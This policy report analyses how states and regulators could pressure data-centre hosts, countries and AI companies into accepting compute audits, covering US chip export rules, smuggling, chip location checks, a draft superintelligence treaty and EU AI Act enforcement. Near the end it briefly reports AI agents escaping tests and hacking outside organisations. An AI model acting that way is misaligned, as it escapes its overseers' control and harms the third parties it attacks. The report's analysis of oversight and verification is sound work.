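China's main substitute is Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The figure comes from a column by a former congressman who opposes the new chip bills, so it needs independent confirmation. He blames American controls for creating this competitor, but Beijing has also been steering its companies towards domestic chips. The number of chips is also a poor measure of how much computing they can do or how well they work together.

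Sellers have limited control over AI chips through software. A chip runs without its maker's authorisation, so an owner who loses updates keeps a working machine that slowly becomes less secure and less compatible with new programs. Engineers have proposed chips with a "usage allowance" that falls with each authorised calculation, so the chip would eventually stop unless someone renewed its licence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, and chips sold before then would be unaffected.

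### What China may buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026 BIS, the export control bureau, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, and began considering each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half the quantity it ships to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which also incur a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country on their way to China. The United States still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

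Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these older chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

Beijing was limiting the trade too, which weakened the American threat to withhold chips. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, roughly as many chips as Huawei had shipped in half a year. Several large Chinese internet companies evidently still wanted them, since each had managed to get about 10,000.

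These controls give Chinese companies little reason to admit inspectors. The ban on the newest chips depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a company in Shanghai cannot escape it by opening its data centre to inspectors. Because such a company has little chance of winning relief this way, r is close to zero in the rule given earlier. The controls may constrain Chinese AI development, but they were not designed to obtain access for inspectors.

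### Renting chips in another country

A company that cannot buy AI chips can still rent time on them. In the mid-2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there were selling computing power to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that such rentals appeared lawful at the time.

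The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

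The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if their networks let them share work as a single system. To stay under the threshold, a customer might try to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it would matter less for running many copies of a finished model.

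Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping anything. A refusal to answer questions can therefore hold up the next delivery without a vote or a sanctions listing. This is conditional market access, though the questions are about who rents the chips, and the answers reveal little about what the customer's models can do.

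The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. BIS says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or make it harder for them to buy chips. The pressure may have had some effect the week before the rule appeared, when Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia had other reasons to want that information, but its data centres would lose much of their business without American chips.

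Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future purchases. But an applicant may be admitting to past violations, because BIS now maintains that the law has forbidden these arrangements since October 2023. Iraq's leaders faced a similar problem when they considered disclosing old weapons work. An explicit amnesty for companies that come forward would remove this reason to stay silent.

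The companies might also win in court. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and had supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites both facts as reasons to question whether existing law allows the new rule. A data centre operator that expects a judge to overturn the rule has less reason to change its business now.

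### Who owns the buyer, and where the chip is

In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half-owned by listed companies. It modelled the rule on the US Treasury's ownership test for asset freezes. Without the rule, a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and exporters may be free to sell to it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the truce is due to expire. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) warns that the rule's future may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on export policy. Chinese companies can reasonably hope that their government will bargain the rule away again.

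Even a perfect record of ownership cannot show where a chip is. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose methods such as visits to count the chips, statements from the companies that hold them, and electronic location checks.

One kind of electronic check works out the greatest distance a chip could be from a trusted computer by timing the chip's reply. The computer sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, and no signal can go faster. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at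 least 17 thousandths. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key.

This location check can show that a chip has left the region, but cannot tell neighbouring buildings apart or show what the chip is computing. An owner can also disconnect the chip, so the law would have to treat a missing response as a refusal, while allowing for ordinary network failures.

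The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the group, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that foreign "neocloud" customers, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for American government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although software that works for a cooperative customer may fail if a customer tampers with it.

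Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text a House committee approved in March refers to "periodic" on-site audits, which could give owners time to move chips before an auditor arrives. Rehman has no legal training, but weapons inspectors encountered the same problem in Iraq. The committee's text also gave the government up to a year to introduce the requirements.

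By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act, the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions to it on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres. If Congress passes these provisions, they could resolve some of the doubts about BIS's authority.

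### How many chips are smuggled

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from press reports, online sales listings and assumptions about how much of the trade those sources miss.

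Ownership records are also too incomplete to rule out large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the world had 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. Some of the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller companies that Epoch could identify, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Most of those may be in lawful use, so their number should not be read as an estimate of smuggling.

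Criminal cases show how the smuggling works. In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people over the export of about 400 older Nvidia chips to China, some bought through a Florida company that claimed to deal in real estate. The next month they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, and two others with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that the group set out dummy servers to deceive people checking on the real ones.

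If that allegation is true, counting boxes is a poor form of inspection. An inspector would need to check serial numbers and see the machines running. A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 chips in servers of eight has 12,500 servers. At one a minute, an inspector working eight hours a day would need 26 days to check them all. Grunewald and Fist reported that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An inspector can check a random sample instead, but this only works if the owner doesn't know in advance which servers it will include.

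The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows that information alone does not lead to a penalty. American officials have been investigating whether the company diverted chips to China. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies had wanted to put it on a list of suspected smugglers, and Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning from May 2026. President Trump defended the commerce secretary and said relations with China were good. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported that House Democrats had asked for records of how officials handled the case.

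The disagreement may explain who wrote the remote-access rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### A target that gets no more chips

Suppose a sender enforces its controls perfectly, so the target keeps every chip it has but never gets another. The example is illustrative, but its main growth rates come from published estimates.

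Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that the computing performance of leading AI clusters had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019. If that rate continues, a target that starts level with the leaders but cannot expand its cluster will have 40 per cent of their performance after one year and 16 per cent after two. The two-year figure would be 44 per cent if leading clusters grew only 1.5-fold a year, and 6 per cent if they grew fourfold.

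Better algorithms let a sanctioned owner do more with the same chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that models trained with a fixed amount of computing become more capable as methods and data improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the owner's chips could do the work of about three times as many after one year and eight times as many after two.

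When its compute is frozen, the target falls further behind the leaders even as its own abilities grow. Which matters more to the sender depends on what it fears. If it wants to stay ahead of a military rival, the freeze helps more each year. If it fears a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the target may need only a fixed level of ability, which it can still reach while far behind the leaders.

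Suppose the dangerous model needs ten times as much computing as the target can provide today. Let g be the yearly growth in its chips if it can keep buying, and a the yearly gain from algorithms. The time in years until it can train the model is

- with a frozen stock: log 10 ÷ log a
- if it keeps buying chips: log 10 ÷ log (a × g)

With g at 2.5, the results in months are:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Keeps buying chips | Frozen stock | Delay |
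|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 18 | 47 | 29 |
| 3-fold | 14 | 25 | 11 |
| 5.3-fold | 11 | 17 | 6 |

The first and last rows use the ends of Epoch's uncertainty range, which are halving times of 14 and 5 months. The delay also depends on how fast the stock of chips would have grown without the freeze. With a threefold gain from algorithms, the freeze delays the target by 7 months if the stock would have grown 1.5-fold a year, and by 14 months if it would have grown fourfold.

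A delay of 11 months could be valuable if the sender uses it to negotiate access or prepare defences. The real delay could be longer, because some chips will fail and the leading companies may keep their best methods secret. It could also be shorter, because the target might smuggle in more chips, or download and adapt a capable model that someone else has published, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

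Better algorithms also make small data centres more important. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a job that needs 10,000 H100s today would need about 1,100 in two years. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A sender that waits two years may therefore have to look for a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably.

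### Slow penalties and fast progress

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a system can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Recent estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic suggest that this length doubles about every four months. The two deadlines BIS set in 2022 for end-use checks total 120 days. If a chip buyer delayed a check until the second deadline, frontier systems could complete tasks about twice as long by the time BIS began proceedings to list the buyer.

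If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in the year that the House committee allowed for introducing location checks. It will grow 64-fold in two years, which is how long a Chinese company must refuse inspection before American stock exchanges can now be closed to it. No one knows whether the trend will last that long, and a system that handles tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Still, successful sanctions in the Hufbauer data took more than four years on average, and it would be reckless to assume that AI will change little in that time.

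A target that has lost its supply of chips will not keep up with the frontier, so these figures overstate how much its own systems improve. They are more accurate for a target that keeps buying chips while officials decide what to do. The remote-access rule avoids some of that delay, because an exporter must hold back a shipment until a data centre's answers are complete. This penalises a data centre as soon as it refuses to answer, but only if it was expecting another delivery.

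## A state that hosts AI compute and rejects audits

No treaty obliges a state to open its data centres to foreign inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to report on how they carry it out but gives nobody the right to enter a building. A government that turns auditors away today is therefore declining to take on a duty, as Britain did in 1932, rather than breaking one it already has, as Iraq and North Korea did.

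The lack of a legal duty to accept audits also limits what sanctioning states can lawfully do. They cannot defend an asset freeze as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure must respond to a breach of international law. They can still stop selling the target their own chips, or stop buying its goods, unless a trade agreement forbids it. Sanctions would therefore have to create the duty as well as enforce it. A Security Council resolution could also create the duty, but the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI compute, could each veto it.

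### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To earn a certificate, a government would have to write international safety standards into its own law and show that its regulators can enforce them. In one version of the standards, governments would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for all the chips it had bought and report customers who were training frontier models. A small country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

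Certified countries would stop importing products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. Each government would apply the restrictions through its own law, much as governments and banks act on FATF's lists, and the organisation itself would impose no penalties.

If a government will not show the organisation's assessors how it supervises its data centres, they cannot certify the country, even if nobody has proved that a data centre is hiding anything. Exporters in certified countries can then no longer ship it chips, and a company that trains medical software there loses its customers in those countries.

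The import rule would be harder to enforce than the chip rule. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a machine whether a model trained in an uncertified country helped design it, and software does not pass through a port. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than goods. Their scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. A government could therefore exempt a suspicious project by moving it into its defence ministry. North Korea claimed a similar military exemption in 1993, but the IAEA rejected it.

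### Making enforcement the default

When governments agree to punish violators, each would usually prefer to keep its own trade and let the others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification, after a period to prepare. A state that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would lose its own certificate and the right to trade freely with certified countries. Governments that wanted to spare a violator, rather than those that wanted to punish it, would then have to act together to change the rules.

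Suppose, using invented figures, that enforcing the rules costs a government 4 units a year and access to the whole world's AI market is worth 10. If certified countries make up 90 per cent of the market, a certificate is worth 9 units and the government enforces. If a country with 30 per cent of the market leaves, the certificate is still worth 6. If another country of that size follows, it is worth only 3, less than enforcement costs, and every remaining government would do better to leave. Trager and colleagues similarly warn that the exit of a key state could reduce the scheme to a weaker one in which governments are only asked to enforce the rules, if it survived at all.

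Somebody also has to decide that a country has failed. FATF, one of the models for the proposal, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has never put it on the black list. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the countries with the most advanced AI a greater say in the organisation, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because they might not join otherwise. These countries are also the most important potential targets, so they would help to judge themselves. The penalty would be automatic only after a decision that could be as political as a Security Council vote, though a small country would find it harder to influence.

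### Would trade law allow it?

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised not to discriminate between one another's goods, and refusing goods because of how the exporting country regulates AI looks like discrimination. Trager and colleagues reply that the rules let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, or what they consider their essential security interests. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade also favours rules based on international standards, which the new organisation would set.

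A government that defended its trade controls as protecting life and health might have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would weigh the importance of that aim, how far the controls serve it, how much trade they restrict, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the controls would probably pass if they were effective. That is plausible for a ban on sending chips to an unaudited data centre. It is less plausible for a ban on washing machines whose maker used an uncertified AI model in its design office, because the machines are harmless and the importing country could ban the AI model instead.

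The security exception is broad but has limits. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether a real emergency in international relations existed. But trade law is unlikely to stop a government determined to impose sanctions. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the controls continued.

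### The draft superintelligence agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, wants governments to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people until they know how to make it safe. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the institute published a draft treaty for this purpose. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring.

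Parties to the treaty could sell chips to one another, with each sale tracked, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to anyone else. A country that wanted a reliable supply would therefore have to join. Outsiders could still rent computing power inside member states, where inspectors would be watching, although Scher and colleagues note that the parties could end these rentals too.

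If the treaty's technical staff could not verify what a member's chips were doing, the member would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The burden of proof would be on the owner, as it was on Iraq under Resolution 687. This rule would hurt the member much sooner than a ban on new chips. But a government that refused to admit inspectors could leave the chips running, and outsiders would have to guess whether they were on from the site's heat and power use.

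The draft provides for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any party could request one, but an Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the Council's first members would be the United States and China. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, far less than the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Meanwhile, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

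The consensus rule is a serious weakness because either of two governments could block an inspection of itself or of a friendly country. The 24-hour deadline would in practice bind only the countries that neither government wanted to protect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless there is a vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by giving both governments all the monitoring data and letting them draw their own conclusions.

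### What would follow a refusal

Under the draft, an accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, states are supposed to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force.

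A party could also take protective action without waiting for the Council, which would review the action afterwards. The party would need credible evidence that the target was developing superintelligence in breach of certain articles, which do not include the one on challenge inspections. Refusing an inspection would therefore not by itself justify an attack. A rival could still argue that the refusal was evidence of such a breach, as American officials did about Iraq.

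The draft contains much less detail on sanctions. It does not specify which ones members would have to impose or what would end them, so a target could not easily judge r, the chance that accepting audits would get the sanctions lifted. The certification scheme is better here because a country would know what it had to do to get its trade back. A treaty could combine that scheme's trade penalties with the draft's short deadlines.

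Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025 as precedents for protective actions. Neither suggests that strikes improve access, since Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years afterwards and Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since. A strike could still serve the draft's main aim by destroying a dangerous data centre, but outsiders would not know how many chips the owner had moved beforehand. The draft bases such strikes on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would object, because the Charter recognises that right in response to an armed attack, and a training run is not one.

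The draft also tries to prevent an exit like North Korea's. A state could withdraw only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These switches would not depend on inspectors getting in, but each government would worry that the other might use them in an unrelated crisis.

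### Is shared fear enough?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an agreement between great powers may need little enforcement. They start from a common argument for racing, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they say, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, its builders might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. Leaders who understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

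They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let x be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10x on average, while racing is worth 2x + (1 − x), so a state should hold back if

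x > 1/9

That is only about 11 per cent, so even poor verification could be enough. Refusing an inspection would also bring its own penalty, because it would lower the other side's estimate of x and might restart the race.

The result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is T instead of 2, the condition becomes x > 1/(11 − T) for T below 10. With T at 8, a state needs to be 33 per cent sure that the other side will hold back, and with T at 9.5 it needs to be 67 per cent sure. Once T reaches 10, no amount of verification gives it a reason to hold back. The argument therefore works best on leaders who think winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it.

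Today's leaders probably do not think so. When President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September 2026 to set up an AI alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an example that Katzke and Futerman themselves give, a government goes ahead despite seeing a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one if it holds back.

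Biological weapons offer a partial test. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history despite the shared fear of disease. But some of its leaders later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which is how cooperation fails in a trust dilemma. Verification may matter more than the threat of punishment between rivals of similar strength.

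The argument hardly applies to a country that only rents out data centres, because its government is not trying to build superintelligence and earns money from companies that might be. Shared fear could still make Washington and Beijing willing to put pressure on that country together.

### What inspectors might carry away

Unlike a missile, an AI model is a computer file that an inspector could copy and take away. The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the data centre also runs software for the armed forces, an inspector could learn something about their plans from what that software does. For a country with frontier models of its own, these risks make C, the cost of letting inspectors in, very large.

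Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that arms control is easiest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is not deeply integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on this research, think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to recognise. Their claim about dependence is also open to question, because companies often use the same data centres to train new models and to run existing ones for paying customers. Keeping military work in separate buildings, as Katzke and Futerman suggest, would reduce what inspectors could see by accident.

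Trager and colleagues would keep foreign inspectors away from the weights. Each country's own regulator would examine its companies, and the international organisation would examine the regulator. But other governments would have to trust a regulator that might be helping to hide the project. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who compared his agency's work to lift inspections and said that if a sign showed the building's owner had done the inspecting, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". The arrangement suits ordinary safety rules better than a suspected secret programme.

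Inspectors could also learn what chips are doing without looking at the model. Chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that are only running a finished one. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that the owner could serve customers but could not practically train a large model. Inspectors would then mainly have to check the connections.

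The owner could also keep a log of the work its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check the results. If 5 per cent of the entries were false, rerunning 60 entries chosen at random would catch at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time. The log would not cover chips in an undeclared building, so the parties would still need challenge inspections.

These methods resemble the sensor that made the 1987 missile treaty acceptable, but most are not ready. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will need regular physical access at first. They accept an estimate that it will be two to five years before chips can securely report on their own use even when a hostile government owns them.

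### Two hypothetical states

A state that won't let outsiders check what runs on its AI chips could be a country of 30 million people with 300,000 imported chips, most of them rented to foreign companies. It could also be a great power that makes its own chips, trains frontier models, has a veto in the Security Council, and supplies minerals or parts that other countries cannot easily replace. China is the obvious example of such a power, though the United States would fit most of the description.

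The estimates below are judgements. They use the terms of the decision rule.

| Term | Mid-sized host | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| S, the loss from fully enforced sanctions | High, but mostly delayed until it needs new chips | Moderate, because it has substitutes |
| p, the share that survives evasion | Fairly high, because large data centres need large shipments | Low to moderate, because many countries would keep trading |
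| r, the chance that opening up brings relief | High if a licence or certificate follows automatically | Low, because rivals restrict its trade for other reasons too |
| q × M, the benefit of a lower risk of attack | Close to zero | Close to zero, or negative if inspectors help rivals choose targets |
| C, the cost of letting inspectors in | Low to moderate, because most of the secrets belong to tenants | Very high |

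The two conditions with strong statistical support both favour the sender against the mid-sized host, because the demand is fairly small and the country depends on foreign suppliers. The best measure is to withhold its next delivery of chips and promise a licence as soon as auditors finish their inspection. If no delivery is due, sender governments could forbid their own companies to rent computing power there, which would cut the host's income at once. Bombing the country or freezing its central bank's reserves would be out of proportion to the demand and might turn a commercial dispute into a matter of national pride.

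Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 10, p is 0.7 and r is 0.8. The host can then expect to save 5.6 units by letting the auditors in, so it does so if C is 3. If another great power offers similar chips without audits and this halves S, the expected saving falls to 2.8 and the host refuses. The sender's leverage therefore depends less on how harsh the sender is than on whether the other main chip-making country cooperates. A tenant could also weaken that leverage, because a host whose largest customer is a company backed by a powerful government may prefer to offend the sender.

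The great power is a much worse target. It may already be under chip controls, as China is, in which case only the additional loss counts towards S. If S is 3, p is 0.5 and r is 0.1, the expected gain from opening up is 0.15 units, while C is perhaps 8. Tripling the sanctions would raise the gain only to 0.45.

Such a state can also retaliate. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In the truce that followed, China suspended some of those restrictions, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. Sanctions over refused audits could easily be suspended in a similar deal.

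Reciprocal inspection is more promising. Suppose the great power values inspecting its rival's data centres at 5 units. That is not enough to make it accept inspection while C is 8, but it would be if less intrusive methods lowered C to 4, even without sanctions. If it later refused inspection, it would lose access to the rival's data centres. Chip controls could still slow it down in the meantime, and the sender could offer to relax some of them as part of the exchange.

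### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Talks between the United States and China have not got as far as inspection. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

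On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from the leaders' next meeting, planned for the following week in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reported that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, and would be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

None of this would let either government check what the other told it. Agreed testing methods could still be useful later, because inspectors would need to know which tests both sides accepted. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path towards a treaty, in which the two countries first open secure channels and exchange information, and only later test ways of verifying chip use. Washington and Moscow took a similar route. They set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to inspect each other's missile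 bases until 1987.

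## An AI company that rejects audits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires AI companies that sell in the EU to let outsiders examine their models. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and is stricter with the most powerful ones. It also applies to foreign companies that sell their AI in the EU (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

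### From a letter to a ban

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks and uses its formal powers when those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its first formal step is to demand documents and information under Article 91. It can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires each request for access to give reasons, set a deadline and mention the possible fine.

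The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code, and the computers that host it, including every level of access that the company gives its own staff. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that it does not learn which tests the evaluators ran. The Commission may appoint independent experts, but has to consider whether they have worked for the company in the past 12 months. Few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked for the developers, so the Commission may struggle to find suitable experts.

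None of these articles lets officials take the access by force. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict its sales.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a risk must be based on an evaluation, so a company that has blocked the evaluation could argue that the Commission has no basis for the request. The article does not require an evaluation for restricting or recalling a model, only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

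Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for refusing access or withholding documents, without having to prove that its model is dangerous. The fine can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

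Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but sets no rate for them. In competition cases, the Commission can charge a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply. Without a daily charge, a company that has already paid its fine has less reason to let the evaluators in.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Makers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data, because they had neither published the required summaries nor joined the informal talks. Their failure to do either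 is the closest thing to a refusal the AI Office has faced. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it learn what a company leaves out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have received the most attention. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

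On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, admitted it had learned of some incidents from the press. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

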